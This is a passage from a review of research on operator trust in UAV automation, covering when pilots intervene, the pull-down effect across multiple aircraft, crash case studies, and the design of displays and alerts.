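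Noticing that automation has become less reliable is even harder. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment by Tan et al. in which 60 people used aids that could deteriorate unannounced. The aids started at 75% or 90% reliability and lost 0%, 5% or 10%, and their errors were either false alarms or misses. The reanalysis examines when, in up to 100 trials, people first reported a change.

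Participants might be slow to report a decline in an aid's reliability because a small decline is hard to distinguish from chance. Over 20 trials, a 90% reliable aid makes two errors on average, and an 85% reliable aid makes three. But an aid that has stayed at 90% will still make three or more errors about 32% of the time. Even over 100 trials, it has a 7% chance of making at least 15 errors, the average for an 85% reliable aid. An operator who reported every apparent decline would therefore often be wrong, but waiting for convincing evidence would mean using a degraded aid for a long time.

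The high error rates in experiments also make it risky to apply the Beta model to real aircraft. After 500 successes, the trusting operator in the earlier example would have a trust value of 0.996, and a first failure would lower it only to 0.990. If that failure nearly destroyed the aircraft, the operator would probably lose much more trust. Guo and Yang's data came from detectors that were wrong 10% to 30% of the time, so they can't be used to determine how people respond to a first failure after years of good performance.

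### Trust during flight tests

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023 with a two-seat light aeroplane that could fly with or without a pilot on board. Its automation could taxi, take off, cruise and land. Three test engineers and two test pilots later went over the cockpit videos and flight data, and estimated how much they had trusted the automation at each moment. They also estimated a threshold, the level of trust they needed to let the automation continue. In this account, the pilot intervenes when the threshold rises above the pilot's trust.

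The test pilots' trust grew slowly during cruising flight, when the automation held its course more precisely and flew more smoothly than they did. The level of trust they needed to leave it in control changed more with the phase of flight. That level was low while taxiing, rose during take-off and was highest during landing, when the aircraft had little height to recover from a mistake. During risky phases, pilots kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the automation, and they relaxed in cruise. They could therefore take over during landing even if they trusted the automation as much as before.

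Pilots sometimes grew impatient and took over during taxiing because the automation accelerated and braked more gently than they would have. They found its performance unsatisfactory, even though the engineers saw it as working as designed.

The estimates of trust are much less reliable than ratings made in flight because participants reconstructed them afterwards, partly from when the pilot had disengaged the automation and how tense the pilot looked. If low trust is inferred from an intervention, it cannot also be used as evidence of why the pilot intervened. Only five people took part, and five of the paper's seven authors worked for Ribbit, the company developing the automation.

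To measure how the aircraft responded to its controls, the team had to make it oscillate at different speeds. Pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the automation was. This is harder to explain as a reaction to poor performance, because the pilots knew the automation could control the movements more precisely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the physical stress of the motion and the feeling of being in control influenced the pilots. An operator on the ground would not feel the motion, and might be more willing to let the automation continue.

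## When operators use the automation and when they take over

Trust ratings may not predict behaviour well enough for an employer to use a questionnaire to find out which UAV operators are likely to take over too early or too late. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on how closely people's trust in automation correlates with how much they depend on it, and found that the average correlation was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

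Trust can still matter when its correlation with use across operators is low. For example, every operator in a squadron might trust the autopilot less and use it less after it fails, even if the operators with the highest trust ratings were not the ones who used it most. An employer comparing operators would still learn little from those ratings about who uses the autopilot more.

### An experiment with Army aviators

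Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, compared trust ratings with behaviour in 17 US Army aviators with an average of 2,188 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on the MATB, handling all four tasks at once. An on-screen panel let them switch automation on or off for any task and prompted them to switch it on when their performance fell below a set level. The automation was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two.

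Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their propensity to trust automation. They rated their workload on a sliding scale during the trials and filled in the twelve-item trust checklist after each one.

The researchers recorded delegation (switching the automation on without a prompt), compliance (switching it on after a prompt) and reliance (how long it stayed on). Unlike in studies of alerts, aviators complied by handing work to the automation, and they counted as relying on it even while watching it closely.

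Aviators with a higher propensity to trust automation gave it higher trust ratings after using it. Each extra point of propensity was associated with 1.38 more points on the trust checklist (p = 0.047), but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 2.74. Neither propensity nor the trust ratings significantly predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The lowest p-value in those tests was 0.39, for the link between trust ratings and compliance.

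The type of task made a large difference to delegation. With 17 aviators and four trials, each task gave 68 opportunities to delegate it.

| Task | Aviators delegated it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping fuel tanks at the right level | 59 of 68 | 87% |
| Holding the cursor on a target | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Retuning radios | 25 of 68 | 37% |
| Watching gauges | 24 of 68 | 35% |

The fuel and cursor tasks need continuous adjustment, which Ranes and colleagues think makes them natural candidates for automation. A radio needs attention only when a message comes in. An aviator could therefore automate the fuel task and handle the radios manually while trusting the automation equally with both.

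Higher workload predicted compliance. Workload ratings averaged 20.8 when aviators followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not. Aviators who are falling behind have good reason to accept help, even from automation they doubt.

Reliability did not significantly affect how much the aviators used the automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. The aviators may also have been unable to tell the versions apart in five minutes. If the automation made ten decisions per trial, for example, the 70% version would make no more errors than the 90% version about one time in five. Different trust ratings for the two versions would have been a sign that the aviators had noticed the difference in reliability.

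Aviators may have been right to use the 70% and 90% reliable versions equally. They scored an average of 1.06 points higher for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was on. If automation that is right 70% of the time does better than a pilot who has three other tasks to do, the pilot should use both versions. An operator's use of automation can therefore be appropriate even if it doesn't change with reliability.

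### What the experiment could have missed

The experiment had too few participants to rule out a moderate link between trust and use. With 17 people, even a sample correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.48. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was about 0.63 or more. The four trials do little to improve the estimate of how propensity relates to use, because each aviator has only one propensity score. The low average correlation in the review by Patton and Wickens is therefore stronger evidence of a gap between trust and behaviour than the lack of a significant link in this experiment.

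Trust might also have affected how closely the aviators watched the automation. Using it more did not make the work feel easier (p = 0.96), and Ranes and colleagues suspect that the aviators kept monitoring it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three eye-tracking experiments. People who trusted the automation's performance more looked at the automated task less often, but trust in its process or purpose was not linked to where they looked. Two UAV operators could both leave the autopilot on for the whole flight, but only the one who kept checking would be likely to notice a false airspeed reading.

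The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of flying experience. Total flight hours did not predict the aviators' task scores, and Ranes and colleagues infer that experience alone does not shape how people use automation. But two people can reach the same score while using different amounts of automation. Every participant was also a pilot, so the experiment could not compare people with and without crewed flying experience. The task took about 20 minutes on a computer and did not involve supervising a UAV or putting an aircraft at risk.

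Ranes and colleagues also recommend leaving operators in control of when to use automation, because delegation was more strongly associated with reliance (coefficient 0.309) than compliance was (0.193). The difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.08 if the two estimates are independent). It could also be due to timing, because an aviator can delegate a task as soon as a trial starts, but a prompt appears only after performance has dropped, which leaves less time for the automation to run.

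### Using automation without trusting it

People may also decide by comparing the automation with themselves. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested this in experiments where participants could choose whether to use automation. In the first, they managed a simulated warehouse, and used the automation more when their trust in it was higher and their confidence in themselves was lower. The relevant quantity is the difference

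D = T − C

where T is trust in the automation and C is self-confidence, rated on the same scale. Suppose one operator gives the autopilot 6 out of 7 and their own flying 7, while another gives the autopilot 4 and their own flying 2. D is −1 for the first operator and 2 for the second. The second operator is more likely to use the autopilot despite trusting it less, so a trust questionnaire alone would put the two in the wrong order. Ranes and colleagues did not include self-confidence in their analysis, and differences in it could have hidden an effect of trust.

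How hard a task feels also affects how much operators use automation. Making the warehouse task harder did not change how much people used it. In Patton's second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third experiment, which used the same task, perceived workload influenced use. This fits the Army result for compliance. An operator who is talking to air traffic control while searching a camera image may accept a prompt simply because they have no attention to spare.

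The pilots whom Grindley and colleagues interviewed often had no manual alternative to the automation, so they had to rely on it whether or not they trusted it. Because a measure of trust cannot predict behaviour that does not vary, researchers can study the link between trust and reliance only where the operator has a choice, such as whether to divert or whether to accept a suggested route.

### How the interviews worked

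Experiments like these can isolate a single choice, but they leave out most of what a UAV pilot has to consider before intervening. Grindley and colleagues reconstructed real events using an interview technique called the Schema World Action Research Method. The technique is based on a 1976 model by the psychologist Neisser, in which a person's knowledge directs their actions, their actions determine what information they pick up, and that information changes their knowledge. A pilot who knows about blocked pitot tubes, for example, might check the airspeed against ground speed, revise their view of the sensor and decide what to check next.

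Plant and Stanton developed the method in 2016 from pilots' accounts of critical events in crewed aircraft. Its 95 prompts cover the pilot's knowledge, actions and available information. *Trustworthy UAV relationships* adapted it for UAVs in 2023 and added questions about trust, drawn partly from existing questionnaires. For example, operators were asked whether they could recall a point when they had not trusted the UAV, and what information would repair lost trust.

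The six operators in that earlier study had logged between 6 and 400 hours with UAVs. When they discussed trust in a single UAV, they referred to their own experience 23 times, to the state of the aircraft 17 times and to facts they knew about the system 15 times. The researchers acknowledge that experience may have come first largely because they asked about it. They also found that the operators' answers varied much more than those of airline pilots in similar interviews. Airline pilots share standard training and checklists, whereas several of these operators worried about the lack of common standards for UAVs.

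In a study by Grindley and colleagues, nine pilots each described two specific interventions, one that they had begun and one that the system had begun or called for. Five of the pilots served in the Royal Air Force and four worked for commercial organisations. They had between 100 and 1,000 hours on medium or large UAVs. The researchers excluded events that had ended in a crash.

| Who began it | Event | Pilots |
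|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Avoiding bad weather | 3 |
| Pilot | Dealing with a fault the system had not yet reported | 3 |
| Pilot | Correcting an input error | 2 |
| Pilot | Avoiding other aircraft | 1 |
| System | Air-data sensor failure | 4 |
| System | Failure of a generator, engine, battery sensor, motion sensor or communications link | 1 each |

Kohn and colleagues class intervention as a form of active distrust, but most of the interventions that pilots began do not fit that description. In six of the nine, the pilot was responding to weather, other aircraft or a mistaken input. A pilot can trust an autopilot to follow its route and still change the route to avoid a storm. Each pilot chose one event to describe, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate how common each kind of intervention is, but counting every intervention as distrust would misclassify many of them.

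Interventions also varied in degree. One pilot did not trust the aircraft to respond correctly to bad information, so they commanded more airspeed to protect it but left the automation flying. Another was content to let a protective feature operate rather than take back full control. A record of whether the autopilot was on would not show the first pilot's distrust.

### What raised and lowered the pilots' trust

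The researchers marked each passage in which a pilot linked a factor to higher or lower trust. The table gives the main factors and the number of passages for each. A dash means the factor came up three times or fewer.

| Factor | Raised or maintained trust | Lowered trust or kept it low |
|---|---|---|
| Direct past experience | 14 | – |
| Factual knowledge of the system | 6 | – |
| Insufficient knowledge | – | 17 |
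| Status of the aircraft | 11 | 16 |
| Display indications | 6 | 10 |
| How the system generated or displayed information | – | 14 |
| Missing information | – | 9 |

Aircraft status appears in both columns because pilots could trust a damaged UAV if they understood its condition. One pilot pointed out that a fixed-wing aircraft can still glide after losing its engine. Another did not trust the UAV during an event "because I don't know what it's doing", but regained trust after looking back and working out what had happened and why. On this evidence, an explanation after a flight could affect whether an operator intervenes in the next one.

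Operators may also take over because they don't understand what the automation is doing. One pilot said that the automation that holds speed or height can appear to do the opposite of what the pilot asked for, which creates an urge to take control until the pilot realises what it is doing. For example, an autopilot might lower the nose to regain speed just after the operator has commanded a climb. An operator who doesn't understand why may override this correct response instead of waiting a few seconds.

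The counts are a rough guide to what mattered. They record passages, so one pilot could contribute several. A second researcher coded about a tenth of the material, and the two researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The difference between 17 passages about insufficient knowledge and 16 about aircraft status is therefore too small to matter. The pilots were also explaining their decisions in hindsight, when they knew what had been wrong and that the aircraft had survived.

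### Pilots with crewed backgrounds

Six of the nine participants had flown crewed aeroplanes and one had flown helicopters. Some, particularly those with crewed backgrounds, did not trust a UAV to manage on its own and continue as planned when something went wrong, so they felt they had to intervene. A few said they trusted the UAV less than aircraft they had flown before.

One pilot objected that a UAV's signals pass through a series of computers and conversions before they appear on a display, whereas in a crewed aircraft they travel from the back of the aircraft to the front. The concern is reasonable because each step can delay a reading or introduce an error. Several participants also valued hearing the engine or the wind, which they had been able to do in crewed aircraft or when standing near a UAV as a safety pilot.

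Grindley and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They interviewed too few pilots who had never flown a crewed aircraft to establish whether crewed experience made the difference, and they followed the interviews with the survey of 38 operators. But the survey measured opinions of UAVs, whereas these pilots were describing a reason to intervene. Nobody has tested whether former pilots intervene more often than other operators when both supervise the same aircraft.

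### What the interview studies recommend

Most of the recommendations by Grindley and colleagues concern the information pilots need to decide whether to intervene. Displays should show trends, so that a pilot can spot a problem before it triggers a warning. A line showing the last few minutes of airspeed would make a slow drift obvious, whereas a number alone shows only the current value. Displays should also mark the safe limits beside each reading, because pilots had to remember them in some of the systems. The control station should detect old or incorrect data and alert the pilot.

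The researchers also want designers to consider sound and touch as well as vision. They found no published research on whether sounds that reflect the state of a distant UAV would help its operator, so this is only a suggestion for experiments. They recommend that pilots practise failures of different severity, to learn how the automation responds as a sensor, a link or a flight control gradually gets worse, instead of learning to recognise a few set emergencies. They also ask designers to allow for the fatigue of constant monitoring.

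*Trustworthy UAV relationships* makes similar recommendations about feedback and training. It suggests that operators gain experience in low-pressure conditions, using more of the UAV's functions as they go. When the UAV is within sight, the display should match what the operator can see and hear. The paper also recommends official standards and certification, so that operators have a better basis for judging what a system can do.

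Neither study tested whether any of these changes would improve decisions. A pilot's memory of lacking a warning is good evidence that the warning was missing or went unnoticed. The pilot can judge much less reliably what they would have done if it had appeared, particularly if they were busy at the time. Some of the changes could also conflict. Adding trends, limits and data checks to a display gives pilots more to monitor, and monitoring was already tiring them.

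### Cutting the engine at 40 feet

A pilot's intervention caused the crash that destroyed a British Watchkeeper, WK050, near Aberporth in Wales on 13 June 2018. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released its accident report in response to a freedom of information request, after removing some of the contractor's technical details. According to BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*, the UAV landed beyond its planned touchdown point and veered to the right. Its computer did not register that it had landed, so it automatically aborted the landing as it approached the end of the runway. The engine powered up and the aircraft climbed away, but the pilot cut the engine when it was 40 feet above the ground. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

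The Ministry's report concluded that cutting the engine caused the accident. If the crew had done nothing, the UAV would have completed its automatic go-around, climbing so that it could make another approach.

The automation made the first mistake by failing to recognise the landing, but the go-around it then began would have saved the aircraft. An engine powering up just after touchdown could easily look like a malfunction. The pilot may have misread the go-around as one, or may have understood it and feared that the aircraft would leave the airfield out of control. The sequence of events does not show which, so the engine cut is not proof of low trust.

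The effect of cutting the engine also depended on timing. On the runway, it could have helped to stop the aircraft, but at 40 feet it removed the power needed to climb and left very little height in which to recover. A pilot who makes the right decision while the UAV is on the ground can still cause a crash by acting on it a few seconds later.

The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes an earlier Watchkeeper crash, before which the aircraft had automatically abandoned two landings. After consulting the officer who had authorised the flight, the crew engaged a master override to prevent it from abandoning a third. The aircraft descended to 22 feet above the runway, then pitched nose-down into the ground. Overriding the abort function had made the crew more dependent on the automation that was landing the aircraft. A single rating of their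 trust in the Watchkeeper could not have captured this decision to override one automatic function and rely on another.

Taking over can also save an aircraft. The investigation report *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2* describes a UAV whose two engines shut down as it prepared to land at Lydd Airport in Kent in December 2020, probably because of a data error on board. A pilot on the ground took control and landed it without damage. Unlike many operators, this pilot could see the UAV directly and had a working means of flying it.

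## Trust when one operator supervises several aircraft

An operator with one UAV can watch most of what its autopilot does, but an operator with twelve sees only a small part of each flight and has to choose which aircraft to watch as well as whether to step in. Delivery companies and air forces are interested in having one person supervise several aircraft because it requires fewer operators. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, the university research alliance ASSURE (2021) examined what skills a person would need to do this in the national airspace.

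### Less evidence about each aircraft

Suppose an operator looks at each UAV in turn for 10 seconds. With four aircraft, the operator returns to each one every 40 seconds, and with twelve, every two minutes. If a pitot tube blocks just after the operator looks away, the false airspeed goes unseen for 30 seconds with four aircraft and 110 seconds with twelve, unless an alert sounds. The operator of twelve therefore depends much more on alerts, and also hears more of them. If each aircraft gives one false alarm an hour, the operator of twelve hears one every five minutes.

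The operator also learns less about each aircraft when supervising more of them. An operator who can check 84 automated decisions in an hour can check 21 for each of four UAVs, but only 7 for each of twelve. A UAV that is right 90% of the time has an 11% chance of getting 21 decisions in a row right, and a 48% chance of getting 7 right. So after an hour, an operator supervising twelve will often have seen no mistakes that distinguish such a UAV from a perfect one.

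In a search-and-rescue simulation by Hartzler and colleagues, participants directed four UAVs in some missions and eight in others. They interacted with each UAV 8.56 times in 12 minutes when they had four, and 5.35 times when they had eight. Doubling the number of aircraft raised their total number of interactions by only a quarter.

### The pull-down effect

With so little evidence about each aircraft, an operator may judge one partly by how the others behave. Psychologists call this system-wide trust, and contrast it with component-specific trust, in which the operator judges each aircraft on its own record. Under system-wide trust, one faulty aircraft can lower trust in reliable ones, which is known as the pull-down effect.

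The early evidence came from studies of people monitoring gauges. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated UAV flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability. Rice and Geels-Blair (2010) reported that unreliable automation could lower trust in reliable automation within the same system. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) found that one 70% reliable aid affected how people used seven perfectly reliable ones. False alarms spread distrust to the other aids more than misses did, and they reduced both compliance and reliance.

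An operator who uses a single reliability estimate for all the aircraft also misjudges the faulty one. Suppose four UAVs each make 20 decisions, and the first gets 6 wrong while the others get none wrong. Together they are right 74 times out of 80, or 92.5%. An operator who applies that figure to all four trusts each good UAV 7.5 percentage points too little and the faulty one 22.5 points too much. The name "pull-down" describes the first error, but the second is larger and probably more dangerous.

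Generalising from one aircraft to another is sometimes justified. If two UAVs of the same type are flying through the same cloud and ice blocks one's pitot tube, the operator should check the other's. The same applies to a software fault in a shared autopilot. In the gauge experiment with seven perfect aids, one aid's errors did not indicate problems with the others, so distrusting the others was a mistake. In practice, operators often won't know whether a fault in one aircraft is likely to affect the others.

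### Telling people which aircraft is unreliable

An obvious remedy is to give operators each aircraft's track record. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, tried this with four gauges. Information and feedback improved people's performance, but their rates of agreement with each aid still mostly reflected system-wide trust.

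*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes a test with 161 students and simulated UAVs. Four UAVs flew to targets, and software labelled the vehicle in each photograph as enemy or friendly. Participants could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label unseen. For some participants, all four UAVs were always right; for the others, one was right only 70% of the time. Half the participants learned each UAV's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response.

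Participants who did not get this information gave the faulty UAV much the same trust ratings as the three perfect ones and checked it about as much. Informed participants gave ratings that followed the UAVs' reliability more closely, but they identified targets only slightly better. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of each aircraft's performance may not remove the effect.

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) are less positive about the information in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, which appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment. They report that informed participants with one inaccurate UAV checked more and rated the other three as less trustworthy, although those three were always correct. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons, since informed participants could rate the good UAVs above the faulty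 one and still rate them below the same UAVs in a fleet with no faulty one.

### Two UAVs at Old Dominion University

In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had participants monitor two UAVs flying to their destinations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson compared reliabilities of 60% and 90%, and compared false alarms with misses.

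Participants tended to trust or distrust the UAVs as a set. When one UAV had low reliability, they trusted and used a perfectly reliable one less, and performance followed the same pattern, so they lost some of the benefit of the reliable aircraft. Jackson and colleagues had found that false alarms and misses affect behaviour differently with a single aid, but an operator with two aircraft also has to work out which aircraft's reliability the errors reflect.

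### Four UAVs and thirteen fighter pilots

In the US Air Force study *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*), Lyons, Mator and colleagues found the opposite. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator supervised four UAVs in each of six scenarios. According to PsyPost, all four UAVs were reliable in two scenarios, and one was unreliable in the other four scenarios.

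Mator and Piper describe the planned procedure in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. The unreliable UAV lags behind in formation and then corrects itself. Pilots must report the error within 20 seconds, and if they do not, an air battle manager tells them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilots choose one UAV to strike a ground target, then say which aircraft, if any, made an error and rate their trust.

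The faulty UAV did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. The researchers also mixed two types of UAV, with different names and supposed capabilities, to see if this helped pilots separate them, but it made no significant difference. Lyons told PsyPost that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to treat the types differently.

The study found no significant drop in trust in the good UAVs, but it could have missed a moderate one. With 13 pilots, a comparison of each pilot's average ratings with and without a faulty UAV present would have had an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it was about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Lyons stresses the small sample and the need for replication.

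The choice of a UAV for the strike also cannot show whether pilots' trust in the reliable aircraft had fallen. A pilot who had lost some trust in all four would still have to choose one, and would sensibly choose one that had not lagged. Even a pilot choosing at random would pick a reliable UAV three times in four. At most, the choice could show that pilots ranked the aircraft correctly.

### Expertise, task or display

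PsyPost favours expertise as the explanation. Fighter pilots have practice in watching several aircraft in formation, and may know that a fault in one need not affect another. But the study didn't test novices in the same simulator, so it can't show that experience made the difference.

The task was also much easier for the pilots. Each saw one kind of brief error four times, and the UAV corrected itself each time. By contrast, a UAV that is 60% reliable gets four in ten decisions wrong. A small fault would probably reduce trust in the faulty aircraft less, leaving less distrust to spread to the others.

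A lagging aircraft is easy to identify because the operator can see from the other three where it should be. An operator who receives a wrong label or warning has nothing to compare it with unless they check other information. In the Old Dominion experiment, participants also managed a collision-avoidance aid. If they thought of it as one system serving both UAVs, they had some reason to let its errors affect their view of both.

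The air battle manager may matter most. The manager told pilots when they had missed an error, and every pilot then had to name the aircraft responsible. Students who received similar feedback in Shaw's experiment also gave the good and bad UAVs different trust ratings, so the fighter pilots may have rated trust much as well-informed students did. The students' performance still suffered, however, and the pilots' task had no close equivalent to classifying a long series of targets.

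The task and the information together seem to explain the result at least as well as expertise does. Researchers could test the two explanations by putting pilots and novices in the same simulator and telling only half of each group which UAV had failed. If uninformed pilots still kept their trust specific to each UAV and uninformed novices did not, expertise would be the better explanation.

### Who should do each task

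An operator supervising many aircraft also has to decide which jobs to hand to the automation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, where m operators share a larger number, N, of vehicles. Ten people with an average of about 270 hours' experience with small UAVs watched videos of package deliveries by 6 and by 12 aircraft. For each of five stages, they rated who should do the work and who should decide how to assign it, on a scale from 0 (manual only) to 100 (automation only).

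| Stage | Who should do the work | Who should assign it | Did trust predict the first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning before departure | 70 | 52 | No (p = 0.40) |
| Route planning | 69 | 62 | No (p = 0.37) |
| Departure and flight | 84 | 80 | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Delivery | 66 | 77 | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Return | 84 | 90 | Yes (p = 0.01) |

Participants mostly preferred automation, and those who trusted it more preferred it more strongly in the three stages after take-off. Zhang and colleagues suggest that trust matters more in those stages because mistakes are more serious and there is less time. Neither workload nor self-confidence significantly predicted any of the answers. The self-confidence result seems to conflict with Patton's finding that people compare their trust in automation with their confidence in themselves, but the study had little chance of detecting such an effect.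 The statistical power of its models ranged from 0.11 to 0.67, below the 0.80 researchers usually want.

The result for trust is also weaker than it looks. Each analysis treated 20 answers as independent, although they came from ten people who each answered twice. The researchers tested 30 links, so one or two should reach significance by chance. Four were significant, all of them for trust, but only the one for departure and flight would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

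Doubling the number of UAVs did not significantly raise perceived workload, which averaged 8.8 with six aircraft and 10.3 with twelve (p = 0.06). Participants were watching videos and did not have to act on what they saw, so they may have had a poor sense of the work involved. Six aircraft may also have been too many already. One participant said, "I would say four is the cutoff."

### Trust during a mission

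Participants in the search-and-rescue simulation directed their UAVs and found 91% of the tornado survivors with four aircraft and 83% with eight. Neither their trust ratings nor their responses to suggested routes differed significantly between the two conditions. A manager who relied on trust ratings to judge whether an operator had too many aircraft would have missed the decline in performance.

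Extra aircraft may not have caused the decline. The search area grew from 1.85 to 3.60 square miles while the number of survivors stayed at 20, and Hartzler and colleagues think the wider scatter made survivors harder to find. But each UAV had about the same area to cover in both conditions, roughly 0.46 square miles with four aircraft and 0.45 with eight. If operators could use eight aircraft as well as four, they might have found a similar share of the survivors, apart from the effect of longer flights to the far end of the map. On average, participants used only seven of the eight UAVs to deliver supplies.

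When a mission began with poor suggestions, participants rejected more of the good ones that followed, an average of 2.68 compared with 2.05 when it began with good suggestions. This did not measurably change how many survivors they found or supplied.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, looked for the same pattern in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience directed four UAVs against enemy air defences. The UAVs' combined sensors gave a confidence score for whether each of five radar signals came from a real target or a decoy. Participants could inspect each UAV's data and learned after each decision whether they had been right. They rated their trust on the same continuous scale used in the search-and-rescue study.

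Trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the advice was good or began well, and 2.37 where it was bad or began badly. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly alter it. But they describe the mission that began well as giving three good recommendations out of five and the one that began badly as giving two, so some of the difference in trust could come from the number of good recommendations. The anchoring conclusion also depends on the text being correct about which mission had consistently bad advice, and their table of missions contradicts the text on this point.

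Higher workload does not always make people follow the automation more. Army aviators in a study by Ranes and colleagues accepted more prompts when they were busier, but in one F-16 mission, participants who reported more workload followed fewer recommendations (a correlation of −0.51). That mission began with three bad recommendations, and participants who had stopped believing the scores may have found it harder because they were doing more of the work themselves.

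The pilots in this study had a higher propensity to trust technology than the novices, averaging 3.96 against 3.58 out of 5. Grindley and colleagues found no difference in propensity between working UAV operators with more and less crewed experience. The pilots were also about 17 years older than the novices, so flying experience may not explain the difference. Because participants rated the system as a whole rather than each UAV, the comparison cannot show whether pilots are better at resisting the pull-down effect.

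### How many aircraft one operator can supervise

The pull-down effect should create more work as the number of aircraft grows, because an operator who distrusts the whole fleet has to check every aircraft in it, whether there are four or twelve. If the operator knows which aircraft is faulty, giving it extra attention takes the same effort in either fleet. The number of aircraft one person can manage therefore depends partly on whether they can tell which one has the problem.

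It also depends on what happens when two need help at once. As an invented example, suppose each UAV develops a fault once in 25 hours, independently of the others, and each fault takes five minutes of the operator's full attention. With N aircraft, the number of times per hour that a second fault begins while the operator is dealing with a first is roughly

N(N − 1) × (1/25)² × (5/60)

These overlaps happen about once in 625 hours with four UAVs and about once in 57 hours with twelve. Tripling the fleet makes them eleven times as frequent, so an operator who copes easily with twelve aircraft in routine flight may still have too many.

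Hartzler and colleagues cite earlier research that put the limit at four UAVs for a person actively controlling them. The participant in the NASA study named the same number. But actively controlling aircraft takes more attention than watching ones that plan their own routes, so four is not a general limit. The Air Force, F-16 and George Mason University experiments also used four UAVs, but the researchers fixed that number in advance, so their use of it doesn't support a general limit of four.

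A regulator could not use these experiments to set a legal limit on how many aircraft one operator may supervise. None of them both varied only the number of aircraft and measured how well people intervened. Hartzler and colleagues also enlarged the search area, and Zhang and colleagues recorded preferences instead. The simulated missions lasted minutes, so they provide no evidence about the eighth hour of a quiet shift.

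The most doubtful assumption in the example is that faults are independent. Aircraft that share software or a satellite link, or fly in the same weather, can fail together. An operator who can handle one blocked pitot tube among twelve UAVs may not have time to handle twelve if all the aircraft fly into the same icing cloud.

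## Designing displays, alerts and handovers

To save a UAV with a blocked pitot tube, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause, decide whether to step in and, if so, take control. Designers can support every step, but a feature that helps with one can cause problems at the next. For example, an explanation that helps operators follow good advice can also make them more likely to believe bad advice.

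### Noticing the problem

An operator is more likely to catch a developing fault if the display shows how a reading is changing. Suppose the airspeed has dropped from 64 to 60 knots in the past minute, and the aircraft stalls at 48. The number 60 looks safe by itself, but a graph would show that at that rate the speed will reach 48 in about three minutes. If the graph also included ground speed, the two lines would move apart when the pitot tube, which senses airspeed, became blocked, although a change in the wind could have the same effect.

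A reading can also be out of date. If the link drops out, the last altitude received may stay on the screen and look like level flight. After 15 seconds, an aircraft descending at 600 feet per minute would be 150 feet below the altitude shown. The display should grey out an old number, show its age, and end the trend line instead of extending it flat. These measures would not reveal a blocked pitot tube, because its false readings still arrive on time.

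There is little evidence for these features. The pilots interviewed by Grindley and colleagues wanted to see trends and to be warned when data was old, but nobody tested whether either would have helped. An evaluation described in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* found that operators of uncrewed vehicles needed important task details on the top-level screen. Engine sound might alert an operator who is looking elsewhere, but this is also untested, and the sounds of twelve aircraft would probably be hard to tell apart.

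### How many alerts are real

An alert can catch the attention of an operator who is busy with something else. But when the event is rare, most alerts will be false even if the detector is very good. Suppose UAVs have 100,000 encounters with other aircraft, and 1 in 1,000 is a real conflict. The alert catches 99% of conflicts and sounds in 1% of safe encounters. It therefore gives 99 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of alerts are real. In general,

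share of alerts that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is the proportion of encounters that are conflicts, H is the proportion of conflicts the alert catches, and F is the proportion of safe encounters in which it sounds.

Designers can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold at which the alert sounds, but the detector will then miss more conflicts. The table shows this trade-off for the same detector, assuming that it gives each encounter a danger score and that the scores for safe encounters and for conflicts follow bell curves of equal width.

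| Safe encounters that set off the alert | False alerts | Conflicts caught, out of 100 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 99.9 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 99.0 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 94.1 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 82.5 | 89% |

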